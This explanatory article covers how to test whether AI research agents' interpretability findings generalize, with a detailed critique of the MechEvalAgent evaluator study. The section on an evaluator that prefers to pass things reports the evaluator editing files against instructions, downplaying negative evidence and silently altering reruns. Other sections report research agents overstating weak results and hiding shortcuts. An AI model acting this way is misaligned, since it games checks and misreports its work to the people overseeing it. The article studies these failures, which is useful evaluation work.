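# Testing whether research findings reported by AI agents hold for new models, new data and related tasks

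## What it means for a research finding to generalize

A research finding generalizes when it holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. A drug that worked in one hospital's trial may not work for patients elsewhere, and results from experiments on AI models can fail to generalize in the same way. The problem has become more pressing because AI systems called research agents now plan and run some of these experiments and report the results. An agent's report might describe a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour, or a training recipe that supposedly makes a model less deceptive. Anyone who wants to use the circuit or the recipe will probably be working with a different model or different data, and needs to know whether the result transfers, meaning that it holds there too.

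### One claim, varied one element at a time

Suppose a research agent reports that "heads 7 and 9 of model M detect sarcasm in dataset D." M is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. Attention heads are components of such a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The agent gave M two thousand sentences from D, half of them sarcastic, and M labelled 85% of the sentences correctly. When the agent switched off heads 7 and 9, accuracy fell to 60%, while switching off other pairs of heads made little difference. This example is invented, but Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, gave research agents open-ended questions that included finding circuits related to sarcasm.

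The original setting consists of model M, dataset D, the sarcasm task and the accuracy score. Changing each one tests a different claim.

| What changes | What the tester does | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Trains M again from a different random start and repeats the experiment | The result does not hinge on one training run |
| Data instance | Uses sentences from D that the agent never touched | The heads respond to D's sarcasm, beyond the two thousand sentences |
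| Dataset | Uses product reviews where D had forum posts | The heads respond to sarcasm in more than one kind of text |
| Model | Looks for heads with the same role in model N | The mechanism is not peculiar to M |
| Task | Checks whether the same heads matter for spotting insincere praise | The heads do something broader than detect sarcasm |
| Measure | Replaces accuracy with the probability that M gives the right label | The effect does not depend on how the agent scored it |

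The rows are largely independent. Heads 7 and 9 might pass every test on new text but have no counterpart in N. They might also play no role in processing insincere praise, which would not contradict the agent's original claim because that claim was only about sarcasm.

For the seed row, the tester has to restate the claim before testing it. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. If the tester retrains M with a new seed, there is no reason for the sarcasm heads to be numbers 7 and 9 again. As Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary even among models with the same architecture and training data. The claim therefore fails at once if read literally. The tester might restate it as "a few heads in the middle layers detect sarcasm", which is already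 more general than the claim in the agent's report. Trott defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so M with a new seed is a different model, though a very similar one.

### Reproducibility, replication and robustness

Several other terms are close in meaning to "generalization", and different fields use them in conflicting ways. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, the Association for Computing Machinery adopted definitions in the 2010s that swapped "reproducible" and "replicable" relative to the older usage in computational science. The definitions below are the older and more common ones.

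The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting the same result from the same code and data. For deep learning, *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) also holds constant the hardware, software and hyperparameters (settings the researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate). Replication means repeating the experiment with newly collected data to answer the same question. Robustness means that other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, which the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls "justifiable alternative analyses", lead to the same result. Generalization is the broadest of the four. The National Academies call research generalizable when a second study finds consistent results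 in contexts or populations that differ from the original one.

For the sarcasm heads, a reproduction reruns the agent's code. A replication draws two thousand new sentences from the forum that D came from and repeats the whole procedure. A robustness check might leave out the sentences on which human labellers disagreed. There is no sharp line between replication and generalization, because new data always differ a little from old data, and a change of source can be small or large. The Turing Way cautions that running an analysis with different software on one different dataset is not enough to make the result general.

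A result can pass all of the narrower checks and still not hold anywhere else. Suppose that people on the forum behind D habitually end sarcastic posts with an exclamation mark, and that heads 7 and 9 respond to exclamation marks. Rerunning the code gives exactly 85% and 60% again. New sentences from the forum give about the same drop because they have the same punctuation, and leaving out the disputed sentences changes nothing. But when the tester switches to product reviews, where sarcastic writers use full stops, the heads turn out to be irrelevant.

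The best recent figures on how much the results of these checks differ are from outside machine learning. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Teams tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the original result for 74% of them. They tried to replicate 164 papers with new data and succeeded for 49%. The two sets of papers differ, so the gap is only a rough guide. Stronger evidence is that the various measures of repeatability were only weakly related to one another, so a successful rerun is a poor predictor of a successful replication. SCORE did not test machine learning, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results there.

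### What can differ between a study and its target

External validity is the social science term for how far a causal conclusion carries over from a study to a target outside it. Political methodologists distinguish four types, according to whether the population, the treatment, the outcome or the context differs between study and target. These types fit experiments on AI models fairly well. In the sarcasm case, the population is the set of sentences. The treatment is what the agent did to the model, which was to switch two heads off. Replacing their output with its average value would be a slightly different treatment. The outcome is the score, and the context is everything that stayed constant during the experiment, including M.

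The boundary between population and context depends on the experiment. If D contains both forum posts and reviews, the agent can measure the effect in each and reweight the results to predict the effect in a mixture with more reviews. This works as long as nothing unmeasured influences both which sentences got into D and how strongly the heads matter for them. If the experiment includes only one model, the agent has no results from other models to reweight. Carrying the result from M to N then requires assuming that every difference between the two models that could change the effect has been measured, and random assignment within M doesn't make that assumption true. This is the main reason to run the experiment on several models.

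Changes of treatment matter most when the result is a method. A finding is a claim about how something behaves, such as the one about heads 7 and 9, while a method is a procedure that somebody claims will achieve something, such as a training recipe that reduces deception. To test whether a method transfers, the tester must decide what counts as the same method, then apply it to a new model and measure what it achieves. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) notes that performance can be brittle when hyperparameters depart from their published values. A recipe may therefore fail on a larger model with its original learning rate and succeed after a day of tuning. The failure is evidence about the recipe with fixed settings, and the success is evidence about the recipe plus the tuning.

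A method can also work for reasons other than the ones its inventors give. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes a case from metric learning, the branch of machine learning that trains networks to place similar items close together. Researchers introduced new techniques but also changed other things, such as the optimizer and some of the network's layers, and compared the whole package with older baselines. This made the techniques' effects look misleadingly large. Someone who copied the entire package might well have got the improvement, so the method could transfer, but the finding that the new technique caused the improvement was exaggerated. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the problem, because it would have repeated the same comparison.

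### Direction and size

In the invented experiment, the effect of switching off the heads is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is accuracy with the heads off and Y(0) is accuracy with the heads on. This is 60 − 85, or −25 percentage points. Suppose a tester finds the corresponding heads in model N and measures an effect of −6 points. The effect has the same direction, which is consistent with the claim that these heads help with sarcasm, but it is too small to support the claim that they account for most of the model's above-chance accuracy.

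Whether the direction or the size of an effect matters depends on how the finding will be used. A theory about where in a model sarcasm detection happens usually predicts only a direction. For a safety method, size usually matters most, since a method that cuts deceptive answers by half may be worth using when one that cuts them by 2% is not.

The direction of an effect generally holds up better than its size. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published claims. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect within 0.05 of a standard deviation, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Just 2% found the opposite effect, and the remaining 24% found no effect or were inconclusive. SCORE's replication teams collected new data for *Investigating the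 replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), and found an average effect of 0.10 on a correlation scale, against 0.25 in the original papers. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because they replicated only positive results and unusually large estimates tend to shrink when measured again. The replication success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of thirteen criteria was used. An evaluator therefore needs to define what counts as a finding holding before testing it.

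A formal test can check whether an effect has the predicted direction in several models. The tester runs the experiment on K models and computes a one-sided p-value for each. This is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the effect did not have the predicted direction. If all K p-values fall below 0.05, the tester may conclude that all K effects have that direction, with no correction for multiple tests. A single inconclusive model prevents that conclusion. A partial conjunction test replaces "all" with "at least r out of K". The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the r-th by K − r + 1, raising any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match it. If five models give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the adjusted values are 0.005, 0.016, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. The fourth is below 0.05, so the tester may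 conclude at the 5% level that the effect has the predicted direction in at least four of the five models.

Extending the finding from those five models to a sixth also requires assuming that the effect in the sixth falls within the range of effects across the five. Under that assumption, if all five effects point the same way, the sixth must too. A tester can make this assumption more plausible by deliberately including models in which the effect should be weak. It is rather implausible if the five models are small and the sixth is a hundred times their size.

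### The scope of a claim

No experiment generalizes to everything, so a finding fails only if it breaks down where its author claimed it would hold. The author therefore has to state the scope before anyone can test whether the finding generalizes. In a letter to *Nature Methods*, Galit Shmueli and Ron Kenett recommend starting by asking what a study is meant to generalize to. A tester who knows the answer can decide which conditions to hold constant and which to change.

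Small differences in wording change the evidence a claim needs. "Model M has this mechanism" concerns one model, and the original experiment tests it directly. "Some language models have this mechanism" needs only one example, which M already supplies, so a failure in model N doesn't refute it. "Language models have this mechanism" needs a sample of language models. A single clear failure refutes this claim if the author means all language models, but is only weak evidence against it if the author means most of them. Testing a claim about most models depends on how the tester picked the sample.

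Trott argues that researchers can't name the population of language models their results are about, because nobody has clear principles for what a representative sample would be. In his own experiments, he cautiously defined a narrow but clear population. He used four small models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with nine random seeds each, and described the population as different seeds of those four architectures trained on the same data.

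An agent's report on the sarcasm heads could similarly claim that "in English-language models of one to ten billion parameters, a few middle-layer heads account for at least half of the above-chance accuracy on sarcasm in social media posts". This claim specifies the models, data, task and measure, and sets a threshold. It may well be false. If the report were instead entitled "How language models detect sarcasm" and included experiments only on M, an evaluator would have to guess what results would count against it.

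### When the researcher is an AI agent

These distinctions also apply to human researchers, but research agents differ partly in how many attempts they can make. An agent can try hundreds of variants of an experiment and report the one that worked, and selecting among that many attempts produces impressive results by luck. Human researchers have long done the same on a smaller scale, a practice known as p-hacking or data dredging. *Reproducibility in Learning* describes the usual outcome, which is findings that look significant but fail when others try to replicate them.

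A newer problem is that language models are trained on much of the published literature. Bai and colleagues warn that an agent testing an established hypothesis may rely on a conclusion it has memorized, whatever its own experiment showed. Agreement between the agent's report and the literature is then weak confirmation, since both may come from the same paper. A new model or dataset with no published answer is a better test because the agent can't have memorized the result. Bai and colleagues also found that research agents often report positive results on weak evidence, so an agent may claim a wider scope than its experiments justify.

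In a study by Bai and colleagues, human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of research, including rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalized. At that rate, one person would need more than five working weeks to check a hundred agent-written reports. This workload is the practical reason for using evaluator agents, which are AI systems that check another party's research by reading it and running its code. Bai and colleagues built one, MechEvalAgent, which works through a checklist.

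## MechEvalAgent: a checklist test run by an evaluator agent

MechEvalAgent evaluates research in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components, such as attention heads and circuits. Bai and colleagues released their paper on the system in February 2026, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, lists it for 2026. Three of MechEvalAgent's 23 checklist items concern generalization.

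Mechanistic interpretability suits an automated evaluator because its experiments need only a model and some computing power. An evaluator can also check many of the field's claims directly, by switching off a component of the model and seeing what changes. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. He argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

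### What the research agent has to submit

Some research agents write a paper, while others produce a folder of scripts, so an evaluator may struggle to work out what the finding is. MechEvalAgent therefore requires four things: a plan that states the goal, hypothesis and intended method; code that carries out the plan; a walkthrough that explains how to run the code; and a report that presents the results and conclusions. The evaluator also sees the instructions that a human gave the research agent.

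An evaluator that has both the plan and the code can notice when an agent has quietly replaced its intended method with one that gave better results. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier blog post about the project, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) wanted the record to include the agent's failed attempts as well. Human papers usually tidy up the history of the research, but an agent's log can show whether the agent changed its hypothesis when the evidence went against it.

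Several specialized agents, all running on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then work through the checklist. Nine items cover coherence, such as whether the code follows the plan, whether the results support the conclusions and whether the report includes any test of statistical significance. Eleven more cover reproducibility. One agent repeats the research from the plan and code in a new session, without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results, and the numbers must agree to within 5%.

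One task concerned how a model predicts three-letter acronyms. The research agent reported a correlation score of 0.66 for its circuit, and the repeat gave 0.72. The research agent had calculated its score on only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the repeat used the whole dataset. The human expert who reviewed the same output hadn't noticed anything wrong.

### The three generalizability items

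The 2025 version of the system tested generalization with a "question designer", an agent that read a finding and invented new situations in which to test it. Tan said the aim was to see whether the finding held in those situations and whether knowing it helped an agent predict what would happen in them. The idea came from a long tradition of showing people a scientific finding and observing what decisions they make with it.

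Bai, Holtzman and Tan wrote that their question designer "often misses the point" and that the agent's interpretation of "generalization" often differed from their own. They suspected that other human reviewers would interpret the word differently again. Tan gave examples of what a reviewer might take it to mean: that the method works on other tasks, that the insight applies to other models, or that the conceptual takeaway carries over to similar contexts.

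In the 2026 paper, Bai and colleagues instead describe an agent that reads the research and answers three fixed checklist items. The table applies them to the invented claim that heads 7 and 9 of model M detect sarcasm.

| Item | What the evaluator must show | Example for the sarcasm heads |
|---|---|---|
| GT1 | The newly proposed concept makes correct predictions about a new model | Some heads in model N play the same role |
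| GT2 | The concept makes correct predictions about a new data instance | Heads 7 and 9 respond to a sarcastic sentence the research agent never used |
| GT3 | If the research proposes a new method, it also works on a similar task | The procedure that found the sarcasm heads also finds heads for insincere praise |

For each item, the evaluator has to verify the prediction on at least one example, which is a low standard. A pass on GT1 supports a claim about some language models, but not about language models in general. GT2 is even easier to pass, because a new sentence from the same forum counts as a new data instance. If heads 7 and 9 actually respond to exclamation marks, they will pass GT2 as long as the new sentence ends with one.

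The items also don't require a dataset from a different source, a new seed or a different measure, though a finding could fail under any of these changes. GT3 applies the method to a related task, but no item tests whether a *finding* extends to related tasks. If a research agent claimed that its sarcasm heads detect every kind of insincerity, the evaluator could answer all three items without testing that claim.

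The evaluator gets up to three trials to identify alternative models or data for a suitable test. Bai and colleagues chose this limit to prevent an unbounded search while leaving the evaluator enough flexibility to explore and give stable, informative feedback.

The paper's wording allows two readings of what counts as a trial. On one reading, a new trial lets the evaluator replace a model it can't use, such as one too large for the available hardware, which is harmless. On the other, the evaluator could also test a suitable model, find that the mechanism isn't there, and move on to another model. It would then have three chances to find its one example, and a finding that holds in only a minority of models could pass fairly often. The phrase "identify suitable alternative models or data" fits the first reading better but doesn't exclude the second. An evaluator could remove the ambiguity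 by reporting every model it tried, including those in which the prediction failed.

The whole evaluation also runs three times, and an output passes an item only if it passes in all three runs. This rule makes passing harder, while allowing three trials may make it easier. A later section works through the probabilities that determine how far these effects offset each other.

### One output, item by item

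The output that Bai and colleagues call "ioi", short for indirect object identification, shows how the items apply to real research. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, human researchers published a circuit for this task of 26 attention heads with seven different roles. The research agent had to test the published hypothesis with its own experiments.

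The agent identified a circuit and checked how much of the full model's performance it retained. For this kind of task, performance usually means the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The agent's code calculated

retained performance = 100 × (average difference with the circuit) ÷ (difference with the full model).

A circuit that explains the behaviour completely should score about 100%, and one that contributes nothing about 0%. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, so it slightly favoured "John". The agent nevertheless concluded in its report that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. MechEvalAgent caught this and gave the output a FAIL on four of the five consistency items. Bai and colleagues suspect the research agent may have remembered the published result from its training data.

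For GT1, the evaluator would choose another language model and derive a prediction from the report, for example that certain heads in the new model will attend to "Mary" when the model is about to produce the last word. If it finds such heads on one sentence, it can record a PASS. GT2 needs only a new sentence, such as "When Anna and Peter sat down to lunch, Anna passed the salt to", and a check that the original heads behave as reported. Whether GT3 applies is debatable, since the agent was repeating an existing experiment. The evaluator could run the agent's code on a similar task if it regards the code as a new method, and would otherwise record the item as not applicable.

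These steps are reconstructed from the wording of the items. The published verdicts are more limited, but they show that MechEvalAgent recorded no generalizability failure for any agent-written output. The ioi output must therefore have received a PASS or "not applicable" on all three items. For GT1 and GT2, a PASS seems much more likely than "not applicable", because a claim about a circuit has implications for other models and other sentences.

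It seems strange that a circuit with −4.2% of the original performance could generalize. The likely reason is that the items are about a "concept", which may be true even though the experiment failed to demonstrate it. Other models may well contain heads that look back at the right name, as the 2023 research suggests, and the evaluator can confirm this without testing whether the circuit in the report works. Also, no rule requires a finding to hold in its original setting before the evaluator tests it elsewhere.

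### The study

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs, ten of each of three types:

- Replications, in which a research agent repeated a published experiment. Besides ioi and the acronym task, these included finding how a model continues "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.
- Open questions, to which nobody had published an answer. Agents investigated how models represent sarcasm, recognize unanswerable questions and handle misspelled words, among other things.
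- Repositories by human researchers, containing the code for published papers. One paper edits factual associations in language models, and another analyses a chess-playing network.

Three human experts, who had all co-written the paper, checked the outputs with the same checklist and instructions, including the tests for generalization. They also rated the quality of the evaluator's reasoning from 1 to 5. Only one expert looked at each output, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would agree. This is unfortunate, because the developers expected human reviewers to disagree about generalization.

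Failures were very common in most of the checklist. According to the evaluator, 28 of the 30 outputs failed at least one reproducibility item and 24 failed at least one coherence item. All 20 agent-written outputs failed the statistical significance item, but only three of the 30 outputs failed any generalizability item.

The evaluator's verdicts matched the experts' in 89.3% of cases for coherence, 80.6% for reproducibility and 81.1% for generalizability. The experts also rated its reasoning highly, giving it an average of at least 4.7 in each area.

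### How many extra problems did it find?

The paper's headline result is that MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. The figure of 51 doesn't match the more detailed results. Bai and colleagues report that, per output, the evaluator found an average of 1.57 coherence problems, 2.83 reproducibility problems and 0.17 generalizability problems that the experts had missed. Over 30 outputs, these averages add up to about 137 problems.

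Most of the gap comes from a mistake in how the averages are described. The averages include every problem the evaluator recorded, whether or not the expert recorded it too. The same chart shows averages for the experts' problems and for the problems both identified, so readers can work out the counts by multiplying the averages by 30 and subtracting.

| | All found by evaluator | All found by experts | Found by both | Found only by evaluator |
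|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 47 | 41 | 35 | 12 |
| Reproducibility | 85 | 42 | 33 | 52 |
| Generalizability | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 137 | 86 | 69 | 68 |

A separate chart of percentages gives the same counts, so the figure should be 68 rather than 137. The paper doesn't explain the remaining difference between 68 and 51. The two figures may combine the three runs differently, though this is a guess. The 137 problems are close to what the strict rule gives, under which one FAIL in three runs is enough. Counting only one run or taking a majority vote would produce fewer. The evaluator found many extra problems on either count, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

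There were so few generalizability failures that the total hardly matters. The paper reports that 57.1% of them were found only by the evaluator, which is four out of seven.

### What the agreement rate hides

The 81.1% agreement on generalizability is little evidence that MechEvalAgent can recognize a finding that doesn't transfer. The evaluator agreed with the expert on 73 of 90 verdicts, one for each of the three items on each of the 30 outputs. Almost all of that agreement was on outputs that both considered fine. The evaluator recorded five failures and the experts recorded three, but only one failure was on both lists. An evaluator that never gave a FAIL would have missed only the experts' three failures.

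Only six of the 17 disagreements can involve a FAIL: the four failures that only the evaluator recorded and the two that only the experts recorded. In the other eleven, one side must have recorded a PASS and the other "not applicable", so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether an item applied.

This explains the worst result in this part of the study, where the evaluator and the experts agreed on only 30% of the replications for GT3, which asks whether a new method works on a similar task. Bai and colleagues attribute this to different views of what counts as a new method. Replications are likely to cause this problem because the agent follows a published approach but writes its own code and makes many small choices. The checklist could avoid most of these disputes by having the research agent state in its report whether it is proposing a new method and what that method is. A low agreement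 rate on GT3 is not evidence that the methods failed on other tasks.

The disagreement about GT1 is more serious because it concerns the standard for passing. Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so a circuit in one doesn't map directly onto another. The evaluator sometimes got around this by testing only a high-level version of the finding. For example, it might record a PASS if the early layers of the new model play a similar role to those of the original. The experts considered this insufficient.

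The experts seem to be right. Early layers of language models tend to do broadly similar work, such as combining pieces of words, so a prediction this general would probably succeed for many pairs of models. It would also succeed for many incorrect findings. If the research agent had named heads 3 and 5 instead of heads 7 and 9, and the evaluator had tested only whether "sarcasm becomes detectable in the middle layers", the wrong finding would have passed as easily as the right one. A useful test needs a prediction that would probably fail if the finding were false. For a circuit, the choice of prediction depends on when two mechanisms count as the same, which is the subject of the next section.

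Limited time may be part of the problem. The experts spent an average of 1.0 hour on each replication, 2.3 hours on each open question and 3.35 hours on each human repository, and they had to cover the whole checklist in that time. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an agent-written output and about an hour for a human one. Finding a circuit in a second model can be a research project in itself, so neither the evaluator nor the experts are likely to have done it thoroughly. Even the cases where they agree on GT1 may therefore rest on fairly superficial tests.

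Experts rated the evaluator's reasoning on generalizability at 4.7 out of 5, although they disagreed with almost one verdict in five. They were presumably judging whether the explanation was sensible given the evaluator's reading of the checklist item. An explanation can be sensible even when the test behind it was too easy, so the high ratings don't show that the tests were hard enough.

### What happens when the evaluator can't run code

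Bai and colleagues also tried two restricted versions of the evaluator. One could read the code but not run it, and the other could read only the final report. Their results on generalizability were completely different.

| | Full evaluator | Reads code, can't run it | Reads the report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs failing GT1 (new model) | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Outputs failing GT2 (new data instance) | 3.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
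| Outputs failing GT3 (method on a similar task) | 3.3% | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| Agreement with experts on generalizability | 81.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that evaluators give too many FAILs when they can't execute code, and that running code provides the grounding for calibrated judgments. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that all three items require the evaluator to verify a prediction through an example. An evaluator that can't run anything usually can't do this unless the original research already included the right experiment. If it applies the item literally, it has to record a FAIL, even when it has no reason to think that the finding wouldn't hold elsewhere.

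The comparison supports running code, because a report alone rarely contains enough information to tell whether a finding transfers, but it doesn't show that the full evaluator's passes are correct. Checking them would require knowing which findings hold in other models, and a verdict from a single expert with only an hour or two is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

The restricted evaluators also show why a generalizability checklist needs a verdict for "not tested". When the only verdicts are PASS, FAIL and "not applicable", a finding that the evaluator couldn't test looks the same as one that it tested and refuted. Someone who read only the restricted evaluators' verdicts would think that almost none of this research generalizes.

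### Why no agent-written output failed

The three outputs that failed a generalizability item were all human-written repositories. None of the 20 agent-written outputs failed one, although at least 18 of them had reproducibility problems. If three failures were spread at random over the 30 outputs, all three would be among the ten human-written ones only about 3% of the time. So the pattern probably isn't just luck, though one or two different verdicts would be enough to change this conclusion.

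Bai and colleagues explain the result by noting that human repositories often contain demonstration code written for a particular model architecture. The agents' tasks weren't designed for specific architectures. An evaluator that tries to run a human repository on a new model may therefore get an error before it can test the finding, so the result doesn't show that agents' findings generalize better than those of human researchers.

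If that is what happened, some of the failures occurred because the code isn't portable. These failures are a problem for anyone who wants to use the research, but they don't show whether the mechanism exists in other models. To test the finding, the evaluator would first have to rewrite the code for the new architecture. A negative result could then mean either that the finding is false there or that the rewrite has a bug.

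The agent-written outputs may have had the opposite advantage, because vague findings are easier to confirm in a new setting than precise ones. The agents' conclusions were also sometimes weak even in the original setting. In the task on unanswerable questions, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but its own validation showed that switching off the circuit had 0.73 times as much effect as switching off randomly chosen components. MechEvalAgent flagged this as a contradiction under coherence, but the output still didn't fail on generalizability. Since the original experiment didn't support the finding, an evaluator that confirms the claimed concept in a second model has either found something the experiment missed or set a test that was too easy.

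Tan described a related problem in an IOI-style task. The research agent's "validation" ran no experiment and only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started from, so any circuit would pass. An evaluator that reused this code on another model would get another pass, which would look like successful transfer.

A simple improvement would be to test generalization only after the finding has passed the relevant checks in its original setting. An output that fails them would get "no finding to test" for GT1 and GT2. The relevant checks wouldn't have to include every item on the checklist, since repetitive code, for example, is no reason to doubt a circuit. But a finding that the agent's own results contradict shouldn't be eligible for a PASS.

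Bai and colleagues warn that passing the generalizability items doesn't guarantee that results transfer to other models or that the method is stable across settings. They also say that passing the whole checklist doesn't guarantee quality, though failing it points to specific weaknesses. The claim about failures is fair for most of the coherence and reproducibility items, where a failure often identifies a missing file or an unsupported conclusion. It is less clearly true of the generalizability items, where a failure might mean only that the code wouldn't run on a different architecture.

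### An evaluator that prefers to pass things

The evaluator may also partly explain the low number of failures. Bai and colleagues observed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use ambiguity in a checklist item to justify a PASS. In early runs it sometimes edited the research agent's files to make an item pass, despite instructions not to, and it sometimes played down negative evidence.

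The team introduced stricter prompts, restricted the evaluator's access to files and used version control to detect unauthorized changes. These measures largely solved the editing problem, but when told to copy and rerun the exact code, the evaluator occasionally ran only some of the functions or altered the copy without mentioning it.

These safeguards work less well for generalizability than for the rest of the checklist. Version control shows what changed if the evaluator edits a file, but the evaluator creates the generalization test, so there is no original file to compare it against. The evaluator decides what the finding predicts, which model to use and whether the outcome is close enough. A lenient evaluator could choose an easy prediction or a very similar model without breaking any rule. The disagreement over early layers suggests that something like this happened, but it is impossible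 to tell from the verdicts whether the disagreement came from leniency or from the difficulty of comparing models of different sizes.

Requiring a PASS in all three runs helps only if the leniency varies from run to run, because an evaluator that misreads an item the same way each time will give the same wrong verdict three times. Most items had identical verdicts in more than 90% of cases, and the generalizability items were among the mostly stable ones. That is good evidence of consistency, but not of accuracy, because all three runs used the same system and checklist. Bai and colleagues suggest using a mixture of models as evaluators, which might help if the models have different weaknesses.

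Under a majority vote, an output fails an item only if it fails in at least two runs. Replacing the strict rule with this vote raised overall agreement with the experts to 89.4%. The vote may remove mistaken FAILs, or the experts may have overlooked problems that only one run picked up, in which case the strict rule would be more accurate despite the lower agreement. Since the main argument for MechEvalAgent is that it finds problems experts miss, agreement with experts can't be the only measure of how good it is.

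The 2025 post and talk both listed evaluating the evaluator as an unsolved problem. For generalization, one approach would be to collect findings that researchers have already tested extensively in other models, including some that held and some that didn't, and hide the answers from the evaluator. The proportion of non-transferring findings that the evaluator marks as failing would be much more informative than its agreement with a single expert. The findings would have to be new or obscure, though, or the evaluator might reproduce the answers from its training data. Bai and colleagues' ten replications come with published circuits, which help with judging an agent's result in the original setting, but the study had no comparable set of findings known to fail in other settings.

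## Deciding whether a second model contains the same mechanism

The head numbers in a circuit don't carry over to another model, even one with the same layout. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have twelve layers of twelve heads, but head 7 of layer 10 lowers the scores of the names it attends to (draws information from) in GPT-2 small and raises them in Pythia-160M. A tester therefore needs another criterion for deciding whether two models share a mechanism. Human experts applied a stricter criterion than the evaluator when they rejected some of MechEvalAgent's tests on new models as too shallow.

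### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott starts from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by their function, timing, connections and gene expression even though brains differ in their wiring. He proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing components of language models. The examples apply them to the invented sarcasm heads.

| Axis | What has to match | Example claim about models M and N |
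|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Both models have heads that raise the score of the label "sarcastic" for sarcastic text |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth in the model | In both, these heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When the components appear during training | In both, they appear after about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
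| Relational | How they interact with other components | In both, they take their input from heads that detect exaggeration |
| Configurational | The region or shape they occupy in the space of weights or activations | In both, the heads' weights lie in the same region |

The configurational axis is the hardest to apply. Two models with layers of different widths have weights of different shapes, so a tester would need a way to put the weights into common coordinates before comparing them.

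Induction heads are Trott's best example of a component that generalizes. They detect that a word has occurred before and predict whatever followed it last time, so after "Dr Okafor" has appeared once, they help the model continue a second "Dr" with "Okafor". Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always working with another head that attends to the previous token. Trott suggests they are this consistent because their function concerns sequences of tokens, which are what the model processes, and because it obviously helps predict the next token. Sarcasm is a human concept with a much looser connection to next-word prediction, so sarcasm heads are less likely to generalize.

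According to Trott, two circuits probably have to match only on the functional axis for a researcher to say that they perform the same function, though matches on the other axes add confidence. He also notes that different systems often achieve the same thing in different ways, as in evolutionary biology. A claim about *how* a model does something therefore needs evidence about how the parts interact, as well as a functional match.

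Trott argues that even if automated tools could quickly find circuits in any new model, researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits resemble each other. This is a reply to the objection that such tools may soon make it unnecessary to generalize from old models. Similarly, an evaluator agent can run a circuit-finding tool on model N, but it can't call the result a successful transfer without comparing the circuit it finds with the one in the report.

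### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested two of his axes, the developmental and the positional, on "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. He examined his 36 Pythia models, which had 14, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. The input was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated

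R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. A head with a score of 0.8 directs 80% of its attention to the previous token on average.

The score of the strongest head rose sharply at about the same point in all four model sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models, with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between the trajectories of two models was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak.

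The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was generally weaker in later ones.

The correlations make the developmental result look a little stronger than it is, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. The fact that the rise starts at the same point in training is better evidence. Trott tracked the highest score in each model at each checkpoint, so one head could have taken over from another without changing the curve. Twelve of his 16 checkpoints were from the first 1,000 steps, so only four could show later changes.

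Trott acknowledges that he identified the heads by where they attend and did not investigate what they contribute to the model's predictions, so his study doesn't test the functional axis. Most developers don't release checkpoints from training, so for most pairs of models a tester can't compare development and can only compare function, position and interactions.

### The indirect-object circuit in two models

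The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good test case because researchers have looked for it in several other models. To complete the sentence about John and Mary correctly, the model has to notice that "John" occurs twice and choose the other name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 of the circuit's 26 heads by role, leaving out the backup heads. It also lists the heads that earlier researchers identified for the same task in Pythia-160M.

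| Class | Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
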